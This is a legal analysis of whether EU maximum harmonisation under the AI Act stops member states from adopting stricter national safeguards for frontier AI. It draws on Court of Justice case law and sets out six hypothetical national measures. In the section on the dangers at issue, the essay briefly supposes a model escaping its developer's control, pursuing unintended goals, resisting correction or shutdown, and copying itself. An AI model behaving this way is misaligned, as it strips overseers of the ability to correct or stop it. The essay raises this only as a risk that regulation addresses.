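# Maximum harmonisation and stricter national safeguards for frontier AI in the European Union

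## What maximum harmonisation is and which AI safeguards are at issue

Maximum harmonisation is a technique of European Union law in which the EU sets rules on a subject that its 27 member states may neither weaken nor exceed. The EU used it in the AI Act, its regulation on artificial intelligence, which entered into force in August 2024. The Act blocks most stricter national rules on releasing frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Member states keep some powers over matters outside the Act's scope, such as national security, and lawyers can reasonably disagree about how much power states keep over the development of models before release.

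### The internal market and the rank of EU law

The internal market, or single market, is the area in which goods, services, people and capital move between member states without national barriers. *The Single Market* (Gilotte and Matelly, 2026) describes the market's purpose as removing barriers to ensure fair competition and promote cooperation between states, and treats harmonised national law as a requirement. Abolishing tariffs is not enough, because a firm may still need 27 versions of one product if every state has its own safety code.

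Kaminski and Selbst explain in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* that the EU has only the powers its treaties give it, and that all other powers stay with the member states. The EU and the member states share power over the internal market, and in a shared field a member state may legislate only to the extent that the EU has not. Lawyers call the resulting loss of national power pre-emption. The AI Act's main legal basis is Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows common rules for the internal market.

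When a national law and an EU law conflict, the EU law prevails. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, established this principle of primacy in 1964 in *Costa v ENEL*. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, the Court reasoned that the member states limited their own sovereignty when they created a common legal system, so they cannot pass contrary laws without calling the EU's legal basis into question. The principle applies to every kind of national measure, from statutes to ministerial circulars. National judges set the conflicting rule aside, so a company can rely on EU law without waiting for a parliament to repeal the rule.

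The two main forms of EU legislation are regulations and directives. A regulation binds citizens, companies and states directly, while a directive instructs each state to pass its own law within certain limits, which leaves room for variation. Kaminski and Selbst give the example of data protection, where national laws under a 1995 directive diverged so widely that the EU replaced the directive in 2016 with a regulation, the GDPR. The preference for regulations continues in the *Aide Memoire for March 2026 European Council Conclusions* (2026), which lists "Favour regulations over directives" and "Avoid gold-plating" among its principles. Gold-plating is the practice of adding national requirements when a state writes a directive into its own law. The AI Act is a regulation, but that alone doesn't settle whether states can adopt stricter rules, because a regulation can leave them room to go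 further and a directive can forbid it.

### A wooden train and a lead limit

Toys are the simplest example of the mechanism. *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) sets the European Union's new rules on toy safety. It applies from August 2030, and until then, according to UL Solutions' *New EU Toy Regulations (EU) 2025/2509 and EN 71-1*, manufacturers may keep selling under the 2009 directive. The legislators aimed to limit lead and five other toxic substances to half the level that the relevant scientific body considers safe.

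Before selling a painted wooden train, for example, a manufacturer in Portugal examines its chemical, mechanical and other hazards and completes a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows that a product meets the law's essential requirements. The manufacturer does this assessment alone unless the product is one that requires an outside certification firm to take part. The manufacturer then puts the CE mark on the train, and shops in every member state may sell it. Each country's market surveillance authority, the public body that checks products, can then test the train and withdraw it if it breaks the rules.

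Suppose the Danish parliament considers the lead limit too lax and halves it. Under maximum harmonisation, Denmark still has to admit the Portuguese train, because a toy that complies with the EU rules may circulate "without additional requirements". Under minimum harmonisation, Denmark could apply its lower limit to all trains sold there, provided that the restriction on trade was justified and proportionate. The factory would then have to make either a separate train for Denmark or a train with less lead for every market. Under either system, Denmark can act against a train that exceeds the EU limit.

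The "maximum" in maximum harmonisation refers to how completely the EU has taken over regulation of a subject, not to how strict the rules are. A maximum harmonisation rule can therefore be laxer than a minimum harmonisation rule.

A single text doesn't guarantee a single level of safety either. *European product act* (Ashton, 2026) reports that between April and June 2025 authorities checked toys and small electronic devices on four major online marketplaces. They found 55% of the products in breach of EU rules, and laboratory testing found 84% dangerous. The check targeted imports with a particular risk of non-compliance, so these figures are weak evidence about the average toy, but they show how much safety depends on enforcement. For toys, enforcement is national and limited, with authorities checking 102 products per million EU inhabitants in 2024.

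### Why the EU accepts the loss of national choice

The case for maximum harmonisation rests mainly on free movement. A firm with one set of duties can comply once and sell across the EU, which probably matters most to small firms, since they can least afford legal advice in every country. Ashton cites a 2025 survey by the European Investment Bank in which 62% of firms described the EU market as fragmented for their main product, the same share as a year earlier. The survey asked about fragmentation broadly, including consumer protection rules, so it is weak evidence about AI in particular. It does help explain why members of the European Parliament voted 459 to 65, in the Parliament's *Implementation and streamlining of EU internal market rules*, to blame "regulatory fragmentation", among other things, for the EU's lagging competitiveness.

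The EU regulated AI before most national rules existed. Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, identifies two motives: existing law did not sufficiently cover some dangers to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the EU feared that member states would write their own AI rules. The legislators noted in the Act's third recital that some states had already begun to explore such rules (recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that explain its purpose). The EU aimed from the start to keep states from being stricter. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, quote the Commission's assessment of its proposal's likely effects, which included the aim of stopping unilateral national measures that might "impose even higher regulatory burdens on operators developing or using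 AI systems".

Maximum harmonisation limits states' freedom to set their own rules. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius give the example of a state that wants to limit the carbon footprint of AI systems on its market, or to make them accessible to disabled people. Under the draft Act, the state would have had to rely on narrow exceptions in Article 114 and obtain the Commission's approval. Their larger complaint was that the law might deregulate more than it regulated. The draft covered all AI systems but placed most of its duties on a small "high-risk" group, so states would lose the power to regulate the other systems while the EU imposed almost no rules on them.

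They were writing about the 2021 draft, but *Legal Imaginations of the AI Act*, a 2026 article in the *Common Market Law Review*, raises the same objection to the Act as adopted. It argues that the Act still occupies almost the whole field of AI systems while regulating only a fraction of them, and that its main effect is probably to displace national power. The article doesn't attack harmonisation itself, but argues that preventing fragmentation was the Act's real purpose and that people should debate it on those terms.

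The objection needs some adjustment for frontier models, because the EU does place duties on them. A state that wants to require more is disagreeing with the EU about how much is enough, which is usually harder to defend in law than regulating where the EU has no rules.

Such a state can still try to persuade the EU to tighten the rules for everyone, and this sometimes works. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, mostly simplified the rules. It also prohibited AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, under conditions that depend on the system's purpose and safeguards. Such a ban covers the whole EU, which no national law could do. But it needs a Commission proposal and the agreement of both the Parliament and the Council, where national ministers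 sit, and no single government controls any of these institutions.

### Frontier AI and the dangers in question

The AI Act separates AI systems from AI models. A system is a product or service that runs on AI, such as a chatbot or a tool that screens job applications. The model is the trained component inside it. A general-purpose AI model can perform many different tasks, and companies can build it into many systems. The Commission's first draft had no rules for such models. Negotiators added these rules after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Kaminski and Selbst describe them as a distinct framework that doesn't fit the product-safety design of the rest of the Act.

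According to the European Commission's guidance, providers of general-purpose models (the companies that develop them and put them on the market) must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, though some open-source models are exempt from part of this. Models with "systemic risk" carry heavier duties. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a model is presumed to belong to this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Smuha writes that providers of these models must also evaluate them, subject them to adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make them misbehave), mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure cybersecurity. The group includes frontier models but also some less advanced ones, because a model that crossed a fixed threshold two years ago may now be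 far behind the best.

Unlike the wooden train, a frontier model carries no CE mark, and the Act requires no certificate before its release. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises frontier models, while a national authority supervises toys such as the train. A member state therefore starts with a smaller role in policing frontier models than in policing toys.

The dangers at issue could cause deaths or damage on a very large scale. A model might help someone with little training to obtain, make or spread a dangerous pathogen. It might find and exploit weaknesses in software, enabling attacks on hospitals or power grids that few human groups could mount. Its developer might also lose control of it, so that it pursues goals nobody intended and resists correction or shutdown. The EU legislators mention lower barriers to biological weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and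 problems of control, including models that copy themselves, in recital 110 of the Act, so a member state can hardly argue that it is dealing with a danger the EU overlooked.

These dangers also differ from lead paint in where the harm occurs. Lead harms the child who chews the train. A pathogen made with a model's help in one country can kill people in another where the model was never on sale. A loss of control could begin inside the developer's data centre, before the company has released anything.

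### Six draft measures

Imagine a member state whose parliament considers the common duties too weak for dangers of this size. It has six draft measures before it.

1. A licence before release. No company could offer a frontier model in the country until a national authority had approved it. Under the AI Act, a provider that has met its duties needs nobody's permission.
2. Compulsory testing by outsiders. Experts independent of the developer would have to examine each frontier model for biological, cyber and control risks. The Act requires evaluation too, but it places the duty on the provider.
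3. A permit for large training runs. Anyone who wanted to train a model above a certain size in a data centre on national territory would need permission first, whether or not the finished model ever went on sale in the EU.
4. Reporting of internal models. A developer would have to notify the authority of frontier models that it uses only inside the company, for example to write its software or carry out its AI research.
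5. A power of immediate suspension. After a serious incident, such as a cyberattack in which a model played a central part, the national authority could order the provider to withdraw the model that same day, without waiting for the Commission.
6. A ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. The ban would cover the attempt as well as the result.

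The release licence and the suspension power concern a model's access to the market, which is the core of what the Act harmonises. So does outside testing, if the state makes it a condition of release. The training permit, the reporting duty and the superintelligence ban apply to work that may never lead to a product, and the official texts differ on whether the Act covers such work. The European Commission tells the public that research, development and prototyping before release are not subject to the Act. Yet in recital 1 the legislators refer to preventing national restrictions on "the development, marketing and use of AI systems", unless the Act explicitly authorises them. That sentence mentions systems but not models, and recitals guide the interpretation of a law but are not binding.

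Drafting will also matter, because much the same safeguard can look like a rule about products or a rule about dangerous activity, depending on the event that triggers it. For example, the parliament could require outside testing as a condition of training instead of release. Similarly, a ban on developing superintelligence would, if it worked, also keep a finished product off the market.

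## How courts decide whether EU law has displaced a national rule

Disputes over pre-emption usually begin in a national court, where somebody invokes EU law against a national rule or decision. It may be a company facing prosecution, or an association that wants to stop a project. The judge can refer a question to the Court of Justice, which interprets the EU act and leaves the national judge to decide the case. The Commission can also sue a member state directly. The Court applies no fixed formula, but its judgments on products raise four questions:

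1. Which matter does the EU act cover?
2. Does the act regulate that matter exhaustively, so that states have nothing left to add?
3. Does the act expressly allow states to go further?
4. If the national rule survives, does it respect free movement, meaning that it pursues a legitimate aim and restricts trade no more than the aim requires?

The label "maximum harmonisation" fits a single matter better than a whole act, because an act can regulate one matter exhaustively and not address another. A lawyer therefore can't predict the outcome of a case just from knowing that an act "is maximum harmonisation".

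### Which matter the act covers

In 2008 the transport authority in Finnish Lapland decided to repair a 35-kilometre track to the village of Raittijärvi. It planned to lay duckboards for quad bikes across the wetlands, supported by old telecommunications poles treated with copper, chromium and arsenic. A local nature association considered the poles hazardous waste and asked the environmental authority to forbid their use. The dispute reached Finland's Supreme Administrative Court, which had to decide whether using the poles required a Finnish environmental permit, even though REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, allowed some uses of such wood.

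It referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber) of 7 March 2013* (2013), known as *Lapin ELY-keskus*, first sets out what REACH allows states to do. They may not restrict a substance that complies with the regulation, but they may protect workers, health and the environment where REACH "does not harmonise the requirements on manufacture, placing on the market or use". The judges therefore had to look at the particular substance. Arsenic compounds are on REACH's list of restricted substances, with detailed conditions for treated wood, and the judges held that states cannot add conditions for a substance on that list. A state that wants stricter rules has to use REACH's clause for urgent risks or bring new scientific evidence under Article 114(5). States could well be free to add conditions for a substance that isn't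 on the list.

But REACH doesn't apply to waste. If the poles became waste when they came out of service, and were still waste when reused under the duckboards, a separate EU directive governed them. That directive obliges states to ensure that waste management endangers neither health nor the environment, and Finnish law required a permit for treating waste professionally. The CJEU left the Finnish judges to decide whether the poles were waste, and said they could take into account that REACH authorised the use. Finland could therefore require a permit for the poles if they were waste, even if REACH barred it from requiring one as a rule about chemicals.

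### Whether the EU rules are exhaustive

A national rule can cover the same subject as an EU act and still add a requirement that the act lacks. The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court of 5 April 1979* (1979), known as *Ratti*, concerned such a rule. Tullio Ratti ran a company that made solvents and varnishes. Under an Italian law of 1963, labels on products containing benzene, toluene or xylene had to state the total percentage of these substances and, separately, the percentage of benzene. An EU directive of 1973 on solvents required labels to name benzene, and in some cases toluene and xylene, but did not require percentages. Italy had missed the deadline for writing the directive into its own law. Ratti followed the directive anyway, and prosecutors in Milan charged him under the Italian law.

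The judges decided that Italy could not apply its labelling rule to solvents that complied with the directive. A state could not impose stricter, more detailed or simply different conditions, whether the solvents were imported or made and sold in Italy. This applied even though the Italian rule might make users safer. The treaty allows states to restrict trade to protect health, but they lose that exception once the EU has harmonised the necessary protection and set up its own procedures for supervising it. Italy could still use the directive's safeguard clause, which allowed temporary measures against a dangerous product under the Commission's supervision.

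Ratti could not, however, rely on a similar directive for his varnishes. The EU had adopted it in 1977, but states had until November 1979 to comply and could apply their own rules until then. An EU directive can therefore exist for some time before it displaces any national rule.

*Ratti* doesn't settle what happens when the EU's rules have a gap. Germany raised that question in *Commission v Germany* (*Urteil des Gerichtshofs (Zehnte Kammer)*, 2014), a Court of Justice case about building products. German building codes required a national mark or approval for some products that already carried the CE mark. The judgment covers three groups: pipe seals, mineral wool insulation, and gates, windows and exterior doors.

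Germany admitted that it required additional tests and approvals for some CE-marked products, but argued that the European standards were incomplete. For instance, there was no harmonised method for testing how mineral wool smoulders, and the standard for doors did not yet fully cover their behaviour in a fire. Germany argued that an incomplete standard was equivalent to no standard, so states could protect people in the meantime.

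The judges rejected this. The directive on construction products already allowed a dissatisfied state to challenge the standard or use the safeguard clause against a product. Germany objected that a challenge would remove the entire standard and that it could not use the safeguard clause preventively. The judges held that a state still had to use these procedures. Otherwise, any state could restrict a product merely because it judged the product insufficiently safe, and the directive would lose its practical effect.

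The Commission won, but only for three groups of products. It had alleged a general breach, but the Court of Justice confined its ruling to those three groups because the Commission had named no others. The judgment came nine years after the Commission sent its first formal letter in October 2005. An unlawful national rule can evidently stay in place for a long time, although companies can challenge it in national courts in the meantime.

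### Whether the act lets states go further

Some EU acts allow stricter national rules on the matters they regulate. A 1993 directive on unfair terms in consumer contracts, for example, allows them throughout the area it covers. Other permissions are harder to interpret. The Tobacco Products Directive of 2014 requires health warnings on 65% of the front and back of a cigarette pack, and it forbids states from keeping compliant products off the market for reasons connected with the aspects it regulates. But it also preserves their right to impose "further requirements" on the standardisation of packaging, if these are proportionate and justified by public health.

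Philip Morris and British American Tobacco challenged the directive in an English court, which referred the case, *Philip Morris Brands SARL and Others v Secretary of State for Health*, to the Court of Justice. The judges had to decide what the permission covered. The British and Irish governments read it as covering every aspect of packaging. The tobacco companies did too, presumably because a permission that broad would have been easier to attack as invalid.

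The judges chose the narrower reading, under which states may add requirements only on aspects of packaging that the directive does not harmonise. A broader power would have let states replace the common rules without using the derogation procedure in Article 114. A state can therefore set the colour of the pack, which the directive does not regulate, but it cannot enlarge the warnings. The judges accepted that packs meeting the EU's rules might not circulate freely everywhere, which they regarded as the inevitable consequence of harmonising only some aspects of packaging.

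Another clause lets a state ban an entire category of tobacco products if the state's particular situation justifies the ban and the Commission approves. The judges upheld this clause too, because the directive did not harmonise rules on whether tobacco products should be lawful at all. A state may therefore have more freedom to ban a category of tobacco products than to change the size of the warnings on them.

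The law on construction products is split in a similar way. The EU harmonises the methods for testing products, while states may keep their own levels of protection and limit values, according to *EU law for construction products* (2018), a page by Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt. This leaves states a good deal of formal power, but that power is of little use if nobody has to measure what a state limits, such as harmful emissions from flooring.

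Germany ran into this difficulty after losing in 2014. According to the Federal Ministry for the Environment's *Construction products* (2017), the government objected to six European standards, this time using the EU's own procedure, and the Commission dismissed two of the objections, on wood flooring and sports surfaces. The ministry warned that manufacturers would no longer have to document emissions from their floors, and that a firm fitting out a nursery could not check them. Germany sued the Commission. EUWID's *ECG confirms European harmonisation of standards* (2019) reports that the General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, dismissed the action in April 2019. The ministry's account comes from a party to the dispute, but its point about measurement seems right, because a state that may choose the level of safety still depends on whoever decides what companies have to test.

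### The free-movement test for rules that survive

A national rule that EU legislation has not displaced must still comply with the treaty, which prohibits restrictions on imports from other member states, and measures with an equivalent effect, unless a legitimate aim justifies them. The best-known case is *Cassis de Dijon*, which the Court of Justice decided in 1979. Cassis de Dijon is a French blackcurrant liqueur with 15 to 20% alcohol. The German authorities refused to let the retailer Rewe sell it because it was below the German minimum strength for spirits.

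The EU had no common rules on producing and marketing alcohol at the time, so no EU law had displaced Germany's minimum alcohol content. Germany defended the minimum partly on health grounds, arguing that weak spirits accustom people to alcohol more easily than strong ones. The judges rejected the health argument because Germans could already buy plenty of weak alcoholic drinks. They also thought a label showing the alcohol content would be enough to keep buyers from being misled, so they ruled against the German minimum.

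A state defending such a rule must identify a legitimate aim and show that the rule serves it and that no milder measure would achieve it. The seriousness of the danger matters a great deal. The Court generally lets each state decide how much health protection it wants, as long as the means are proportionate.

A state can defend a stricter rule as a proportionate way to protect life and health only if the EU has left it room to act. In *Commission v Germany*, the German government made this argument as a fallback defence of its extra requirements, and the Court of Justice did not assess it. Where the EU has harmonised a matter exhaustively, judges compare the national rule with the EU act, not with the treaty's provisions on free movement. A government worried about catastrophic risk may find this the hardest part of the doctrine to accept, because it can lose without any judge weighing how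 grave the danger is.

### French certification of prescription software

The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* (2017), known as *Snitem*, is the closest of these cases to a national AI licence. It concerns a French government rule that made certification compulsory from January 2015 for all software that helps doctors prescribe medicines. France's national health authority set the standard, and accredited bodies certified products against it. Some requirements concerned safety and good medical practice. Others had more to do with cost and transparency. The software had to help reduce the cost of treatment without lowering its quality, allow doctors to prescribe by a drug's generic name, and disclose who had developed and funded it.

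Philips France sold a program for use in resuscitation and anaesthesia. A doctor enters the patient's data and the intended medicine, and the program checks the dose and warns of dangerous combinations. It already carried the CE mark as a medical device. Philips and Snitem, a trade association for medical technology companies, asked France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, to annul France's certification requirement for such programs. They relied on the EU's 1993 directive on medical devices, which prohibited states from creating "any obstacle" to the sale of CE-marked devices. They also argued that France could not justify a general certification duty under the directive's safeguard clause, which is for devices that a state has found to be dangerous.

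The Conseil d'État referred only one question, whether software can be a medical device if it doesn't itself act in or on the human body. The Court of Justice answered that it can, because classification depends on the purpose the manufacturer intends. A program has a medical purpose if it compares a patient's data with the medicine the doctor is considering and detects interactions or excessive doses. A program that only archives records, or tells the doctor a drug's generic name, has no such purpose, even if it is used in a hospital.

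The judges added that software with a medical function must carry the CE mark for that function, and may then circulate in the EU without "any additional procedure, such as a new certification". This statement is part of their reasoning. Their formal answer deals only with the definition of a device, and the Conseil d'État still had to decide what happened to the French decree. That is a weak reason to discount the statement, because the judges were following their own 2009 judgment in *Nordiska Dental*.

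The directive covers only those modules of a program that count as medical devices or as accessories to them. France could therefore still require certification of a module that merely stores records or displays generic names, provided that the requirement passed the free-movement test. These modules are the least likely to hurt anyone. But France could no longer require certification of the dose-checking function, where an error could kill a patient.

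The directive's recitals also preserve national measures for managing the funding of health insurance. France could perhaps have achieved part of its aim by reimbursing only certified software instead of barring the rest from sale, but the judges did not rule on this.

### How closely an AI licence resembles the French scheme

Like the French scheme, the imagined member state's licence for frontier models would require national approval before sale, on top of the duties in EU law. It would apply to every frontier model, including those that nobody had found to be dangerous, so the state could hardly present it as a safeguard measure.

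The analogy is weaker on the legal text, because the Court of Justice based its reasoning in *Snitem* on the CE mark, which frontier models do not carry. High-risk AI systems do carry one, so the judgment applies much better to a national certificate for a tool that screens job applications. The government could also point out that France was adding a second check to the EU's conformity assessment, whereas a licence for frontier models would not duplicate any EU certificate.

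Neither difference looks decisive. The dispute in *Ratti* did not depend on a CE mark either. The solvents directive had a clause forbidding states to obstruct compliant products, but the Court of Justice described that clause as merely "the necessary complement of the substantive provisions". An AI company could similarly argue that the EU's duties on evaluation and risk mitigation form a complete set, and that the EU deliberately chose not to require prior approval. It could also cite *Commission v Germany*, where the Court did not let a state fill a supposed gap on its own.

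The government could reasonably reply that the EU acts on solvents, chemicals, tobacco, construction products and medical devices all contained an express clause protecting compliant products, and that Germany had official procedures for getting a deficient standard reviewed. The AI Act's articles determine whether it offers equivalents for models. On the case law alone, the company probably has the better argument against a licence for release, but it would need more than *Snitem* to win.

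The two sets of rules also define their subject differently. General-purpose software falls outside the medical rules even when doctors use it, because its maker didn't intend it for a specifically medical purpose. The EU regulates frontier models, however, because they are general-purpose. A state therefore can't argue that a model falls outside the EU's rules because its developer never intended it for anything dangerous.

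The treatment of modules in *Snitem* may be more useful to a cautious government. France kept its power over functions outside the directive, and a state could similarly try to regulate an activity outside the AI Act, such as training, instead of the model's release. However, in *Lapin ELY-keskus* the CJEU held that REACH displaced national conditions on the manufacture and use of arsenic compounds as well as on their sale. A training permit could therefore be displaced even though it applies before a model reaches the market.

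## Which frontier AI rules the AI Act takes out of national hands

The EU laws on solvents, chemicals, tobacco, construction products and medical devices all contain a clause that stops member states from obstructing compliant products. The AI Act's articles contain no such clause, for AI systems or for models. The closest equivalent is the last sentence of recital 1, where the legislators wrote that the Act prevents member states from restricting how companies develop, sell or use AI systems, unless it expressly allows them to.

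A company challenging a national licence requirement must therefore rely on the Act as a whole. It can cite the recital as a guide to what the legislators meant, but the Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a preamble cannot justify departing from the articles. The missing clause probably weakens the company's case only slightly. In *Ratti* the Court treated such a clause as a mere complement to the substantive duties, so the outcome depends mostly on which matters the Act's articles regulate and how completely.

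### What the articles harmonise

The Act's contents, listed in Article 1(2), include harmonised rules on placing AI systems on the market, putting them into service and using them. For general-purpose AI models, the list includes harmonised rules on placing them on the market, but not on putting them into service or using them.

Under the Act, a company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model in the EU in the course of business, for money or free of charge. It puts a system into service when it supplies the system to a customer for first use, or starts using it itself in the EU for its intended purpose. The Act has no equivalent term for a model that its developer keeps in-house.

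The word "harmonised" leaves open whether the rules only set a minimum or also prevent member states from adopting stricter ones. The recitals suggest that they do prevent it. In recital 3 the legislators warned that diverging national rules may fragment the market and reduce legal certainty, and they called for a consistent level of protection across the EU. They also wrote in recital 176 that member states cannot sufficiently achieve the Act's aims alone, but this is weaker evidence because most EU laws include a similar sentence to justify acting at EU level.

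Article 2 excludes from the Act systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, most systems released under open-source licences, and much of the research that precedes a product. The July 2026 amendments, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, changed other parts of Article 2 but not the research exclusions.

### What the permissions for stricter rules imply

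The Act expressly allows stricter national law on remote biometric identification and on the protection of workers. Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance, for example by matching faces in camera footage against a database. The Act bans police from doing this in real time in public places, except for a few purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. Police can use these exceptions only in a state that has passed a law allowing them. Article 5(5) lets a state adopt all, some or none of the exceptions, and pass more restrictive laws. Article 26(10) gives states the same freedom over searches of recorded footage.

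Under Article 2(11), states may keep or introduce laws that better protect workers' rights when employers use AI systems, and may encourage collective agreements that do so. A state could presumably forbid employers from dismissing anyone based solely on an AI system's assessment.

These permissions would be nearly pointless if states could exceed the Act whenever they liked, so a court could reasonably infer that states may not exceed it elsewhere, at least on matters within its scope. The phrase "unless explicitly authorised" in recital 1 supports that inference, as does recital 37, which places the national choice on biometric identification "within the exhaustive framework set by this Regulation". In 2026, the legislators again granted a permission explicitly, adding an article that lets states allow real-world testing of AI in products such as cars and trains. They expected states to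 notify the Commission before using it.

The inference is weaker for the workers' clause than for the biometric ones. Under Article 2(11), the Act does not preclude such laws, and this wording may only confirm a power that states already had. The inference also doesn't apply to matters outside the Act, since a state needs no exception from a rule that doesn't cover them.

These permissions help little against catastrophic risk because they concern how the police or an employer uses an AI system. A government could use them to keep a face-recognition tool away from its own police, but the vendor could still sell the tool to other customers. A government also could not easily present a licence for frontier models as a workers' right, because the licence would protect the whole population from the model rather than employees from their employer.

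### The duties on frontier developers

The Act defines a systemic risk as one that arises from "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, the series of companies that build on a model and sell the results. The risk that a model helps people make a pathogen could easily meet this definition.

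Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if its measured capabilities are high enough or if the Commission designates it. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have such capabilities, though its developer may try to rebut this. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) explains the threshold partly by the fact that developers allocate the computing power and can tell how large the model will be. The Act relies on that knowledge when it requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will be met, which can be before training ends.

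Article 53 applies to all general-purpose models and mostly concerns information. Besides the documentation, copyright policy and training summary, a developer must give companies that build on its model the information they need to understand its capabilities and limits. Article 55 adds duties for systemic-risk models on evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity. Its wording is broad, requiring developers to mitigate risks from a model's development as well as its release or use, and to protect the physical infrastructure as well as the model.

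Unlike the lead limit for toys, these duties set no numerical limit. Article 55 requires a developer to mitigate the risk of a biological attack but doesn't specify how small the remaining risk has to be. The Act already has a procedure for filling in this detail, in which developers, the AI Office and national authorities can take part. Article 56 provides for codes of practice, and the EU can later adopt harmonised standards. A government would therefore have a weak argument that the open wording lets each state set the level it wants.

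The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, adds many commitments for developers who sign its safety and security chapter. They agree to assess four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They have to decide in advance which level of risk they would accept, and send the AI Office a report on each model. They also have independent evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. They have two days to make a first report after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

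So the Code already contains a milder form of compulsory outside testing, but signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta refused. Signatories may rely on the Code to show that they comply with Article 55, while companies that don't sign must show the Commission that they have other adequate means of complying.

If a member state made the Code compulsory for every developer that offers a frontier model in the country, it would take away a choice that EU law gives those developers. A court would probably see a conflict, even though the Code's content comes from the EU. The same reasoning applies to making outside testing a condition of release. In recital 114 the legislators mention testing by the developer or by independent outsiders, "as appropriate", which suggests that they considered outside testing and decided against requiring it in every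 case.

A state can no longer avoid these rules by arguing that the EU's duties for models are still to come. Tullio Ratti could not rely on the varnishes directive because the states' deadline for complying with it had not passed, but the AI Act's rules on models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The law firm Sorainen (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission enforces the Act.

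### Whether the rules on models are less exhaustive

A government defending its licence could point out that recital 1 rules out national restrictions on "AI systems", a term that doesn't include models. Elsewhere the legislators named both when they meant both, as in the research exclusions, which cover "AI systems or AI models". Recital 8 also connects free movement with rules for "certain AI systems". On this argument, the Act prevents member states from adding stricter rules for chatbots and hiring tools but sets only minimum requirements for the models inside them.

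The history of the text explains the omission better. The sentence in recital 1 was already in the Commission's 2021 proposal, and negotiators evidently left it unchanged when they added the chapter on models. They did update Article 1(2), which, unlike the recital, is binding. It describes the new chapter as harmonised rules for placing models on the market. The European Commission (2025) has since described the Act's aim as a "well-functioning internal market for AI systems and models".

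The argument would also produce odd results in practice, because users normally reach a model through a system, such as a chatbot or a programming tool. If a state refused to license a model, neither the developer nor any other company could offer systems built on it there. The state would therefore be restricting AI systems, which even a literal reading of recital 1 rules out.

Article 88 is a further obstacle because it gives the Commission exclusive powers to supervise and enforce the chapter on models. In the recitals to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the legislators went further and wrote that the Commission has "exclusive competence as regards general-purpose AI models". They also extended the AI Office's exclusive supervision to systems built on a general-purpose model when the developers of both belong to the same corporate group. There are exceptions, but a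 frontier developer's own chatbot will usually come under the AI Office, even if one subsidiary trains the model and another sells the chatbot.

Article 88 settles who enforces the EU's duties on models, which is a separate question from who may make law. Its text preserves the division of powers in the treaties, under which the internal market is a shared power, and a recital can't make that power exclusive to the EU. But this distinction would do little to help a government defend its own controls on models. A national licensing authority would have to examine the same models for the same dangers as the AI Office, and could refuse a model with which the AI Office was satisfied. Courts would probably regard that as interference with the EU's supervision, whatever the national law called it. A national power to suspend a model after an incident would conflict with that supervision more directly,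 because the Act gives the Commission its own power to have a model restricted or withdrawn.

The Act harmonises both the placing on the market and the use of systems, but only the placing on the market of models. The rules on models therefore look as exhaustive as those on systems where they apply, but they cover fewer stages of a model's life. The difference between systems and models matters for this reason, rather than the one the government gives.

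### Training and research before release

One of the two research exclusions in Article 2, Article 2(6), exempts systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", such as a model that a university builds only to study proteins. Recital 25 explains that other AI systems remain subject to the Act when researchers use them, so a commercial chatbot that the university uses to plan experiments would not be exempt.

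Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act, whatever their purpose, until a system or model is placed on the market or put into service. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The legislators confirm in recital 25 that it includes "product-oriented research", so a company that trains a model to sell it also benefits from the exclusion. A frontier training run in a data centre in Finland or France would therefore normally fall outside the Act while it is under way.

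An exclusion of this kind can mean that the EU left a matter to the states or that it wanted the matter to stay unregulated. *Lapin ELY-keskus* supports the first reading, because REACH excluded waste and Finland could require a permit for the poles in that case if they were waste. However, a separate EU directive on waste obliged Finland to protect health and the environment, and no similar EU law requires states to control AI training.

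The open-source exclusion shows why an exclusion may not always restore national power. If this one did, a state could put heavier duties on a free chatbot than on a commercial one, although the legislators obviously meant to relieve open-source developers. They gave a similar motive for the research exclusions, which are meant to support innovation and respect the freedom of science. A company could also point out that recital 1 mentions national restrictions on "development".

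The better reading still seems to be that member states can regulate training. The legislators wanted to spare researchers the burdens of one law, but that doesn't bar all other laws, and nobody supposes that an AI laboratory is exempt from national fire or planning rules. The word "development" in recital 1 can't easily extend the Act to an activity that Article 2(8) excludes in binding text. *Commission v Germany* is also a poor precedent for the company, because mineral wool was within the directive on construction products and the standard merely lacked a test for smouldering, whereas training before release is outside the AI Act.

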